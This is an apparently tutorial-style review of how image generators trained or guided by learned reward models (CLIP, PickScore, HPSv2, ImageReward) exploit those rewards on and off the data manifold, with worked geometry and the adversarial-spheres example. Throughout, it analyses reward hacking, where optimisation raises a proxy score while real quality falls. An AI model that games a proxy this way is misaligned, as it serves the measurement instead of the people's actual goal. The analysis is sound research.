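# On-manifold and off-manifold exploitation of reward models by gradient-trained generators

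## Reward gradients, data manifolds and two kinds of exploit

A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs and stands in for human judgement or some other true objective. Developers need one because people cannot rate every image, sentence or robot movement that a system produces during training. They adjust the generator, the system whose outputs the reward model scores, to raise the scores. When the reward model is a neural network, its score has a derivative with respect to every number in the output, and an optimiser can follow these derivatives, together called the reward gradient, to increase the score. Often the score rises but the outputs don't improve, which is called reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term slightly more strictly, for cases where results on the true objective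 get worse.

One kind of exploit can produce an image that looks like coloured noise to a person. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient of CLIP's similarity score upwards until the image reached 0.6 with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs with plain captions get about 0.3, and unoptimised white noise gets about 0.25.

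The other image is an attractive portrait of a person with six fingers on one hand. In *HandEval*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked eight experts to rate the hands in 100 pictures from ten image generators. The rank correlation between the experts' ratings and PickScore, a widely used reward model for images, was 0.003. PickScore therefore gives an optimiser almost no signal for correcting the hand, and the portrait can keep its high score.

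Both images are bad but score well, although the portrait is very nearly a photograph and the noise is nothing like one. It matters which kind of failure a gradient-trained generator tends to produce, because keeping outputs close to the data would prevent the noise but could easily leave the portrait's flawed hand.

### What an optimiser can move

Write the generator as x = G(z; w). The output x is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. The noise z is random and changes from one output to the next, while the weights w are the numbers that training adjusts. The reward model turns x into a single score r(x). Let g be the derivative of r with respect to x, let J be the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to z, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to w. The chain rule gives

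∂r/∂x = g,  ∂r/∂z = Jᵀg,  ∂r/∂w = Kᵀg.

Every method starts from the same vector g. What differs is where the method sends it.

One way to optimize the output directly is to repeatedly add a small multiple of g to x. The generator supplies at most the starting image, and the updates can move x in any direction in pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues made their noise images this way.

Moving the noise is more restrictive. A step of size η along Jᵀg changes the output by roughly ηJJᵀg, so any component of g orthogonal to the changes that z can produce has no effect. If the generator can produce only images on a low-dimensional surface, the output stays on that surface. This limits strange outputs, but less than it might seem to, because the surface may already contain bad images and an optimiser can push z to values that random sampling would almost never produce.

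Updating the weights removes most of that protection. A step along Kᵀg changes the output for every z at once and changes the set of images the generator can produce, and nothing in the formula keeps the new set close to the old one.

Most image generators in this literature are diffusion models. Their developers take real images, add Gaussian noise, and train a network to estimate the clean image from the corrupted one. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. Many of these models, Stable Diffusion among them, do this in a compressed "latent" space, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. With forty steps S₁ to S₄₀ and a decoder D, the generator is

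x = D(S₄₀(… S₁(z) …)),

and J is a product of forty-one matrices. Carrying g all the way back is expensive, so methods take short cuts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, run the sampler without recording gradients up to a randomly chosen late step, and let the reward gradient reach the weights through that step only. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) splits the journey in two. The method first carries the gradient from the image through the decoder to the latent, and uses it to build a slightly better latent within a fixed distance of the original. It then adjusts the weights towards that target.

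### Manifolds and the two parts of a gradient

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Real images occupy a tiny, structured region of the space of all such lists. Researchers usually idealise this region as a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface near which the real data lie. For photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, Salvatore and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 45. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of real data, so every claim about distance from it relies on an approximation.

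The support of a distribution is the region to which it assigns probability, and it may cover only part of a manifold. For example, a photographer who works only in daylight produces pictures from one part of the manifold of possible photographs. Night scenes are on the same manifold but outside the support of this photographer's distribution.

At each point on a manifold, some directions stay on it and others leave it. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give the standard definitions. For a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space, the tangent space at a point is the k-dimensional space parallel to the manifold there, and the normal space is the (d − k)-dimensional space at right angles to it. For example, turning a sitter's head slightly moves a portrait in a tangent direction, while adding faint static moves it in an almost entirely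 normal direction.

Any gradient therefore splits into a tangent part and a normal part, g = g∥ + g⊥. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot policies, gives a simple example. The data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane with coordinates (u, v), and the learned score is u + 0.75v. The gradient is (1, 0.75), with tangent part (1, 0) and normal part (0, 0.75). An optimiser that follows the whole gradient leaves the data at once because of the 0.75 coefficient on v, which data on the axis cannot determine.

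A high normal percentage alone is not evidence of an exploit, because in high dimensions nearly every direction is almost entirely normal to the data manifold. A random vector in a 150,528-dimensional space would have about 0.03 per cent of its squared length along a 45-dimensional tangent space. A reward gradient that is 99 per cent normal by the same measure is therefore far more aligned with the tangent space than a random vector would be.

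The split is also exact only for infinitely small steps. From a point on a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.1 along the tangent ends about 0.005 outside the circle, and these errors add up over repeated steps, so Liu and colleagues correct the endpoint of each step as well as its direction.

### The image reward models

A reward model's accuracy depends on its training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs farther apart. This training uses no human ratings, but researchers still use the similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector as a reward, called CLIPScore. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), for example, adds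 it to three scorers trained on human preferences.

The aesthetic score comes from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that takes a CLIP vector and predicts a rating from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the developer made the predictor, including the choice of architecture "just from visual inspection". HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, *Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) and PickScore (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, *Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) are CLIP models trained further on human choices between two images for the same prompt. ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) was trained on the same kind of comparison but starts from BLIP, another network that relates images to text.

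| Reward model | Starts from | Human judgements in training | Images judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | nothing | none | 400 million captioned images |
| Aesthetic score | CLIP | ratings of 428,632 images | about 60% contest photographs, 34% generated images, 6% logos |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 645,090 choices | outputs of four generators, plus everyday photographs |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices, ties included | generated images only |
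| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons, including a small test set | generated images only |

The loss function behind these preference models uses only the differences in score between images that somebody compared. If people preferred image a to image b, Xu and colleagues minimise −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Annotators compared recognisable pictures, so the score of a square of static is whatever the network's weights happen to imply.

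All five are now old. *HPSv3* (2025) uses a larger vision-language model as its base. In a human comparison of two generators that differed only in the reward model used to train them, the one trained with *HPSv3++* (2026) beat the one trained with HPSv3 77.5 per cent of the time. Much of the evidence on reward hacking in images still comes from the older scorers, and its numbers may not hold for the newer ones.

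### Three places where an exploit can lie

A high-scoring bad output can lie entirely off the data manifold. The coloured noise is a clear example. No camera or painter would produce it, and the reward model is extrapolating into a region its training data carried no information about.

An exploit can also lie on the manifold of real images but outside the reward model's training data. Taylor and colleagues ran the aesthetic score over 81,444 artworks. It gave 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality, to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. These are all real pictures, so they are all on the manifold. Most of the rated images were contest photographs, however, so the predictor had to extrapolate to oil paintings. A generator trained to maximise this score could drift towards Parisian boulevards while still producing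 plausible images. It is hard to say whether this preference is an extrapolation error or a faithful copy of the raters' taste, and the audit finds signs of both.

Finally, an exploit can lie within the region that the data cover well. The six-fingered hand is probably an example. Xu and colleagues list distorted and duplicated body parts among the familiar faults of image generators, and the comparisons behind ImageReward used the outputs of such a generator. Examples of the fault were available, yet the resulting scores reflect it only weakly. Reward models often make errors even on the kind of data they were trained on. On held-out prompts from its own dataset, PickScore agreed with users 70.5 per cent of the time, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties and on which guessing gets 56.8 per cent. An optimiser has only to find images that the model scores higher than users would,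 and it can do so without the reward's gradient. Hong and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning, and duplicated limbs and similar distortions appeared under every reward they tried.

An on-manifold exploit, in the usual loose sense, is any bad output that scores highly and still looks like it could belong to the data. The term unfortunately covers both extrapolation along the manifold and errors in regions the training data covers well, which need different fixes. More varied data should help with extrapolation, but more data of the same kind may do little about a fault that annotators overlook or the network cannot detect.

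### Off which manifold?

Calling an output "off-manifold" requires specifying which distribution it has left. There are at least three candidates: natural data, the reward model's training data, and the generator's outputs before optimisation. The coloured noise lies far from all of them, so it is off-manifold whichever is chosen, but whether the portrait is off-manifold depends on the choice.

The portrait is off the manifold of natural photographs, though only in a small patch around the hand, because cameras almost never record such a hand. It is an ordinary sample of the generator's original outputs. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) shows extra and missing fingers in the output of generators that had not been tuned on a reward. The portrait is very likely also on the manifold of the training data for PickScore or ImageReward,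 which consists of generated images. Whether it counts as an off-manifold exploit therefore depends on which data defines the manifold. This choice matters in practice because a penalty that ties a generator to its original outputs cannot rule out a defect that those outputs already had.

Different fields define the manifold by different reference data, often without saying so. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) use the manifold of natural images of one class, such as handwritten fives. Liu and colleagues use the actions in a robot's demonstration data. Both the policy and the first version of its critic (a learned estimate of future reward) are trained on that data, so the candidate manifolds nearly coincide at the start. Some authors use the word differently. The "perceptual manifold" of Salvatore and colleagues is the set of all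 images to which a network gives a high score, including exploits. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) defines the manifold as a surface in the space of input noise and projects gradients onto its tangent space without reference to where real images lie.

### The link to adversarial examples

Much of this vocabulary comes from older work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that a classifier gets wrong, even though it gets x right and δ is small, typically too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find δ by following a gradient, as in reward optimisation. However, an attack on a classifier has to stay within a fixed distance of an image whose correct label is known, while a generator in training has no such limit unless someone adds one.

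A popular explanation is that adversarial examples work because they lie off the data manifold, where training has not constrained the classifier's behaviour. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, list this hypothesis beside others based on the near-linearity of networks, features that predict well but break under tiny changes, and the networks' internal weights. Salvatore and colleagues, who favour an explanation based on the very high dimension of the set of high-scoring images, report that the field has reached no consensus. They also point out that the off-manifold explanation cannot be complete, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too. Those were ordinary generalisation errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on fresh test images.

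## Guiding a diffusion sampler with a reward gradient

Two coordinates are enough to work out an off-manifold exploit in full. Suppose every data point lies on the line x₂ = 0, the true reward is x₁ − x₂², and the learned reward is x₁ + 3x₂. Both rewards equal x₁ on this line, so the learned reward is correct on every data point, and more data from the line would never reveal its error elsewhere.

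The gradient of the learned reward is (1, 3) everywhere. Ten ascent steps with step size 0.1 from the origin lead to (1, 3), where the learned score is 1 + 9 = 10 and the true reward is 1 − 9 = −8. The learned score rises by 1 at every step. The true reward is 0.01 after the first step and negative from the second step on. If the optimiser keeps only the tangent part of the gradient, (1, 0), ten steps with the same step size end at (1, 0), where both rewards equal 1.

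As in Liu and colleagues' example, the data cannot determine the coefficient on x₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. A learned reward of x₁ − 3x₂ would fit equally well and would send the optimiser to (1, −3), where the true reward is again −8. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, the coefficient would keep its random starting value. A penalty on large weights would shrink it towards zero and remove the exploit.

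### What the data leave free

The example is a special case of a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020, in *Fairwashing explanations with off-manifold detergent*. In Mackey and colleagues' version, the data lie on a smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For any conservative field of normal vectors along the manifold, there is a smooth function that is zero everywhere on the manifold and has those vectors as its normal gradient.

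Adding that function to a reward model doesn't change any score on the manifold. The tangent gradient also stays the same, because it depends only on those scores, but the normal gradient can take any value. In the example, the added function is 3x₂. On a curved manifold, one can construct the function by finding the manifold point p nearest to each nearby x and taking the dot product of x − p with the vector chosen at p. The result is zero on the manifold and grows at the chosen rate as x moves away from it.

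The theorem shows only that such functions exist, and training may never find them. Mackey and colleagues stress that a real network's normal gradient is not arbitrary, because the network's capacity, the optimiser's tendencies and explicit regularisers all constrain it. In the language models they studied, the normal part of the derivatives even carried much of the useful information. But they also exploited the freedom deliberately, by adding a small trained component to LLaMA-3.2 3B. This moved "toaster" to the top of a derivative-based readout of the model's internal state and pushed "banana" down to rank 83, while the model's most likely continuation of the test sentence stayed the same. So data on a manifold cannot rule out a bad normal gradient, and how bad it is in a given reward model has to be measured.

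### Adding the gradient to the sampler

Guidance is a way of using a reward gradient without changing the generator's weights or searching for a better starting noise. It adds a small push towards higher reward at each denoising step. In continuous time the guided sampler follows

dx = [½x + s(x, t) + γ(x, t)] dt + dW,

where dW is fresh random noise and γ is the guidance term. The score s, which the network estimates, is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, so it points towards places where noisy data are more common. (It has nothing to do with the reward model's score.) With γ = 0 the equation produces ordinary samples.

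*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the obvious choice of γ, a multiple of the reward gradient at the current noisy image, causes problems when the data lie in a linear subspace. The paper writes each data point as AU, where U has d coordinates, A is a D × d matrix with orthonormal columns, and d is much smaller than D. The possible data points then form a flat d-dimensional sheet in D-dimensional space.

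For such data the score splits into two parts. One moves the sample within the sheet. The other pulls it back toward the sheet and equals −x⊥/h(t), where x⊥ is the component of the noisy sample normal to the sheet and h(t) is the variance of the remaining noise. This pull acts like a spring that stiffens as the noise disappears. A reward gradient that points out of the sheet opposes this pull at every step. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 considers the worst case, a linear reward whose gradient g is entirely normal to the sheet, with a push of strength at least b₀. The average sample is then displaced from the sheet by Cg, where C is greater than e^(−5/2)b₀, or about 0.08b₀.

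This bound depends on the noise schedule, which the proposition fixes at h(t) = 1 − e^(−√t). With the textbook schedule h(t) = 1 − e^(−t), the pull toward the data grows so fast at the end of sampling that an ideal sampler, with a perfect score and infinitely small steps, would cancel any bounded push from the reward gradient. Real samplers take perhaps thirty or two hundred steps with an imperfect network, so the experiments are better evidence of the problem than the proposition.

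### Looking ahead to the clean image

Guo and colleagues' alternative is to apply the reward to a prediction of the finished image instead of the noisy one. At each step the network's score already gives an estimate of E[x₀ | xₜ], the average of all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy image xₜ. The user picks a target reward y, and the guidance term is

γ = −β(t) ∇ (y − gᵀE[x₀ | xₜ])²,

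with the derivative taken with respect to xₜ and β(t) setting the strength. By the chain rule this is a multiple of Jᵀg, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted clean image with respect to the noisy one. The reward gradient therefore has to pass through the denoiser before it reaches the sample.

The paper proves (Theorem 1) that this guidance term always lies in the subspace, for any distribution of data within it and any vector g. Noise perpendicular to the subspace gives no information about which clean point the sample came from, so the prediction depends on xₜ only through its coordinates within the subspace, Aᵀxₜ. The prediction is an average of points in the subspace, so it also lies there and must have the form A·m(Aᵀxₜ) for some function m. Its derivative matrix therefore has A on the left and Aᵀ on the right, and so does the transpose. Multiplying any vector by the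 transpose gives a combination of the columns of A, which lies in the subspace.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the data are spread along the line with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted clean point for a noisy (x₁, x₂) is then (αx₁, 0), where α is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the data. This prediction does not depend on x₂, so the guidance has direction (α, 0) and the coefficient of 3 drops out. Look-ahead guidance therefore projects onto the manifold without needing an explicit description of it.

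Guo and colleagues tested this on simulated data with D = 64 and d = 16, training a network of 14.8 million parameters on 65,536 points. They measured a sample's departure from the subspace by dividing the length of its component outside the subspace by the length of its component inside. Unguided samples had an average ratio of 0.039, so the network had learned the subspace well. The test was hard because the reward depended on a direction with a ratio of 9, whereas a random direction would have a ratio of about 1.7. Their plots show much larger ratios under naive guidance than under look-ahead guidance, even though they raised the target reward by less per round for the naive method (0.2 against 0.9).

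The theorem assumes a perfect score and a flat manifold. The paper's only evidence for a curved case is an experiment with data filling a ball in 64 dimensions, where look-ahead guidance strayed less from the data than naive guidance did at the same reward.

### Inside the subspace but far from the data

Theorem 1 shows that samples stay on the flat sheet, but it doesn't limit how far they move along it. Because the sheet is infinite and the data cover only a limited part of it, the theorem doesn't rule out samples far from the data.

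Lemma 3 of the same paper shows how far the guided samples move when the network's score is linear, which amounts to treating the data as Gaussian. Their mean shifts from the data's mean in proportion to the target y minus the data's average reward, with no upper limit. If the data has variance 1 along the line, a target of y = 10 puts the guided samples near x₁ = 10, ten standard deviations from the mean.

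In the original example this is harmless because the learned reward is correct everywhere on the line. Suppose instead that the true reward rises only until x₁ = 3 and then falls at the same rate. Only about one data point in 740 lies beyond 3, so a reward model could easily learn the rise and miss the fall. At x₁ = 10 the learned reward would be 10 and the true reward −4. The samples are still on the line, so this exploit comes entirely from extrapolation along the manifold.

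The pretrained generator pulls samples back towards the data to some extent. Guo and colleagues also study guidance in rounds, recomputing the gradient each time at the average of the latest samples. For a concave reward and suitably chosen targets, they prove (Theorem 2) that the samples' mean converges to the point in the subspace that maximises the reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the data's mean, measured in the data's standard deviations, so it is strongest in directions where the data vary least. This protection is fairly crude, because if the data form two clusters, the penalty is smallest at the midpoint between them, where there may be no data at all. The penalty also fades if the developers retrain the network on its own guided samples. The mean then converges to the reward's maximum in the subspace, and in the simulation the samples left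 the region of the original data.

They ran the same procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an artificial reward, the output of an image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights, so a higher score means nothing to a person. Larger targets produced higher final scores, and as the scores rose, the pictures changed from photographic scenes with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylised ones. Stable Diffusion normally can produce stylised pictures, so the samples seem more likely to have moved along the manifold than to have left it, though the pictures alone can't confirm this.

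### What exact guidance would do

Much recent work on guidance aims to sample from the reward-tilted distribution, whose density is proportional to p(x)e^(λr(x)). Here p(x) is the density of the generator's ordinary outputs, r(x) is the reward, and a larger λ gives the reward more weight. The tilted density is zero wherever p is zero, so a sampler that sampled from it exactly would never leave the generator's support, however wrong the reward model was. If the support is the line x₂ = 0, every sample would stay on that line. The sampler could still oversample plausible outputs that the reward model overrates, so exact guidance would prevent off-manifold exploitation but not on-manifold exploitation.

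Samplers miss this target because the exact guidance term takes too much computation. It is the gradient of log E[e^(λr(x₀)) | xₜ], where the expectation averages over every clean image the current noisy one might become. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan et al., 2026) points out that the usual shortcut, which replaces all these images with their mean, is fast but biased, and often fails when the possible images are very different. If a noisy image could become either a panda or a lion, the mean is a blur that is neither, and the reward gradient is computed at that blur. On a curved manifold, the mean generally lies off the manifold. This problem does not arise in the flat subspace of Theorem 1, which contains the mean of any two of its points.

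Their own method trains a network, the meta flow map, that jumps from a noisy image to a random clean image consistent with it in a single step. The reward model then sees something like a finished picture. But even with perfect samples of this kind, the result can be badly off if the sampler uses only one per step. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solve the case of Gaussian data and the reward −‖x − a‖², which is highest at a point a. For data of variance 1 and λ = 2, their formulas give:

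| | Share of the distance from the data's mean to a | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One-sample guidance | 1.28 | 0.018 |

The guided samples overshoot the reward's optimum and lose nearly all their variety. Averaging over k samples per step helps little, because the result stays within a distance of order √(log k) of the one-sample result. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, meaning that the samples fit the reward while losing fidelity to the generator's distribution. The calculation has no separate true objective that the reward could fail to match, but it shows that guidance can severely distort the samples even with a simple reward and a perfect generator. Because the Gaussian data fill the whole space, none of this distortion involves leaving a manifold.

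The paper's images from FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, show similar failures. Guided by ImageReward, the model drew an archaeologist without the brush the prompt asked for, and a single dramatic mine scene instead of a picture split between a miner and a family dinner. With a reward for brightness inside a circle, it removed a welder from the frame, leaving more room for light. Weaker guidance in the early, noisy steps, on a schedule derived from the Gaussian case, restored the brush, the split scene and the welder. These are a few chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report how often each failure occurs.

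Samples can also leave the manifold when no reward model is involved. Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. According to *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026), strong classifier-free guidance drives samples off the learned manifold. An off-manifold output from a guided sampler is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a flaw in the reward model.

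### Steering ImageNet classes towards other classes

Potaptchik and colleagues trained their meta flow map on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "lion", and the base sampler receives only a class label. When they steered it with HPSv2 towards a written prompt, all the agreement with the prompt had to come from the reward gradient, which made this a useful test of reward guidance. On several rewards, one steered sample scored higher than the best of 1,000 unsteered ones.

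*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (2026) examines whether such gains are real. The study tests 50 pairs, each consisting of the class given to the sampler and a prompt for a different class. The distance between the two, measured with CLIP's text vectors, varies across pairs. The outcome depended on this distance, and steering worked for nearby classes. When the sampler was given the class "panda" and steered towards a lion, a held-out classifier gave the resulting images a 0.81 probability of being a lion.

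Past a certain distance, the steered images still had a high reward but no longer had recognizable content. Their HPSv2 score was 0.34, close to the score when the class and the prompt match, but two held-out classifiers assigned the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. Their score on ImageReward, which was not used for steering, was −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matched images. In the feature space of DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, the images were far from both the starting class and the prompted class. The same pattern appeared when PickScore supplied the gradient.

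Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case. The meta flow map passes the reward gradient through clean-looking samples, which is a more careful form of look-ahead than the one Guo and colleagues analyse. The steering still produced high-scoring failures. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object don't lie on a flat surface, and the region between two classes may contain no real images.

The DINOv2 result shows that these failures are far from pandas and lions, but not that they are far from all natural images. An odd but possible animal could also be far from both classes. The average of 0.14 is also ambiguous, since it could come from images that each faintly resemble the prompt or from a few successes among many failures.

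The paper warns that all four of its checks share CLIP-style pretraining, and it treats them as proxies for the truth. Checks that share HPSv2's blind spots would tend to agree with it, so their disagreement at long distances is fairly convincing evidence of failure, while their approval of the lion is less convincing evidence of success. The study is also limited to one sampler.

Dandapanthula and Boffi's theory suggests a reason for the threshold. They consider data in two separate, equal clusters and a reward that penalises everything in one of them by a fixed amount. As the penalty grows, the exact tilt moves nearly all samples to the better cluster. Guidance with any finite number of samples per step still leaves half of the generated samples in the penalised cluster, because the reward is flat within each cluster and so supplies no gradient. Generating n guided samples and keeping the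 best yields one from the better cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n). HPSv2 is not flat within a class, but its local gradient may likewise contain much more information about how to raise the score nearby than about how to reach a distant class.

One remedy in the steering study adds a weighted term to the reward, based on a classifier's estimate of how valid the image is. Raising the weight preserved the class better but lowered the steering reward, and the two varied along a smooth curve. The study describes this as a trade-off and explicitly not as a fix.

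### Several rewards at once

Developers often want an output to satisfy several conditions, and usually add the reward gradients together. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, find that this makes drift worse when the gradients point in different directions. They bound the squared distance between the intended and actual distributions of samples by a sum of three terms. One term is proportional to G(G − 1)(1 − cos φ), where G is the number of rewards and cos φ is the average cosine of the angle between their gradients. Going from two rewards to four multiplies G(G − 1) by six. The experiments suggest that conflict between gradients causes the error, which an upper bound alone can't show.

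The cleanest experiment uses a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians whose density is known exactly, with two classifiers as rewards. When the two requested labels were compatible, 94.00 or 89.00 per cent of the guided samples, depending on the labels, landed where they should under the data distribution. When the labels conflicted, 71.70 per cent did. Yu and colleagues' remedy measures the disagreement between the gradients and, where it is large, switches to a separately trained estimate of the future reward. This raised the figure to 93.80 per cent, compared with 75.20 per cent for PCGrad, an older method that projects away the conflicting parts of gradients. The stray samples fell into regions of low density, which is a departure from the support. Yu and colleagues call them off-manifold, although data that fill a plane have no normal directions.

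In a robot task the damage was larger. A policy that always stacked cubes successfully without guidance succeeded only 9 per cent of the time when guided to avoid two new obstacles and move smoothly. With the correction, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The obstacles were real constraints specified by the designers, so errors in a learned reward can't explain the drop. The guided motions included erratic spinning and tangled paths that the base policy had never learned.

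In a face-editing test, Yu and colleagues used CLIP, a learned reward, to steer portraits towards pairs of descriptions such as "sad" and "angry". The CLIP score was almost the same with ordinary guidance (0.290) and with their correction (0.291), but the correction raised similarity to the original person's identity from 0.543 to 0.681 and the score from a separate image–text matching model from 0.525 to 0.597. The correction is hard to train with CLIP, because the gradient still produces artefacts that raise the CLIP score without changing what the picture means.

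## Errors on two spheres whose manifold is known exactly

The manifold of real photographs has no known equation, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*) introduces a dataset whose manifold has a simple one. The paper studies classifiers and has no generator or reward model, but it is still probably the cleanest demonstration that an optimiser can find a learned function's errors without leaving the data manifold.

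### The task and the network

Each data point is a list of 500 numbers. Half the points are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15 always gives the right answer, and the network has to learn an equivalent rule from examples.

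Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million distinct points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. The error rate on each sphere is therefore below about 3 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Searching without leaving the sphere

Their "manifold attack" looks for errors on the sphere itself:

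1. Start from a random point on the inner sphere.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the point, and take a step of size 0.01 in the direction that increases the loss.
3. This step usually moves the point off the sphere, so divide the point by its length to bring it back to radius 1.
4. Stop if the network now assigns the point to the outer sphere. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to 1,000 times.

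The division in step 3 projects each point exactly onto the inner sphere, so every point the search reaches is a possible data point whose correct label is still "inner". If we treat the network's output as a learned score for being on the outer sphere, the attack is an on-manifold exploit in the strictest sense, because it raises the score of points that stay on the inner sphere.

The attack found errors, and the nearest one it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are typically about 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, and the closest pair among 10,000 points that Gilmer and colleagues sampled was 1.25 apart. The true average distance to the nearest error may be smaller, because a gradient search can miss the nearest one.

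They also ran the search for all 1,000 steps to find the worst errors it could reach. On a flat slice through the centre in two random directions, the network's boundary was close to ideal. On a slice through two of these worst-case directions, the network assigned the whole circle of the outer sphere to the inner class. Random testing would almost never reveal this, because such slices make up a tiny part of the space.

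With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors once the network was well trained, but with 100 dimensions the nearest errors were about 0.7 away.

It is unclear whether these errors count as extrapolation. The training data are spread evenly over the sphere, so no region is covered less than another. But in 500 dimensions, even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new point is about 1.2 from the nearest one. The network therefore has to extrapolate everywhere, and it nearly always does so correctly.

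### Why rare errors lie near almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues prove that unless errors on such a sphere are extremely rare, most points on the sphere are close to an error. The proof relies on an odd property of high-dimensional spheres.

The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/500 and a typical coordinate is about 0.045 in size. Over the whole sphere, a single coordinate closely follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500. About 99 per cent of points therefore lie within 0.12 of the equator's plane, whichever direction we call "north".

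Now suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong, and all its errors are in a cap around the north pole. To contain 1 per cent of the points, the cap has to start 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of only 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. A typical point near the equator is therefore about 0.10 from an error. (On an ordinary circle, an arc containing 1 per cent of the points would be about 1.6 from the average point, measured along the circle.)

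Spreading the errors out differently doesn't help. A classical theorem in geometry shows that, among all sets of a given size on a sphere, a cap has the greatest average distance from the other points. If μ is the error rate, n the dimension and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

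For 500 dimensions this gives:

| Error rate on the sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

To double the distance from its value at a 1 per cent error rate, the error rate must fall to about one in 600,000. With a hundred times as many dimensions, every distance in the table would be a tenth as large.

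The formula is approximate, but *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact version for large sets. In 500 dimensions, all but about 3 in 100,000 points on the sphere are within 0.2 of any region that covers half of it.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on datasets of different sizes, and measured error rates and distances to the nearest error during training. The distances were always near the greatest possible for the error rate, even for a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. So the distances were small because the networks made some errors in 500 dimensions, not because the errors were unusually badly placed. The bound puts no limit on a classifier with no errors.

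### Average accuracy and search

One of the three designs is simple enough to show exactly why testing misses what a search finds. This "quadratic network" computes

s = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned. It answers "outer" if s is greater than 1. It is correct everywhere if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1.

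Suppose that α₁ is 1.2 and the other 499 are 0.8. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so s = 0.8 + 0.4z₁², and the network is wrong only where |z₁| is larger than about 0.71. A typical coordinate has size 0.045. A bound on spherical caps in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the chance of a random point landing in the error region below 10⁻⁷⁶, so no test set would contain such a point.

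The manifold attack finds this region easily. The gradient of s has components 2αᵢzᵢ, so each step stretches the first coordinate by a larger factor than the others, and the rescaling removes their common growth. Unless z₁ starts at exactly zero, its share rises at every step until the network fails. One bad coefficient hardly affects the result at random points, which average over all 500 coefficients, but gradient ascent moves toward the coordinate with the worst coefficient.

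This error is far from a typical point, so an attacker limited to tiny changes couldn't use it. A generator in training usually could, so the existence of errors matters more in its case than their distance.

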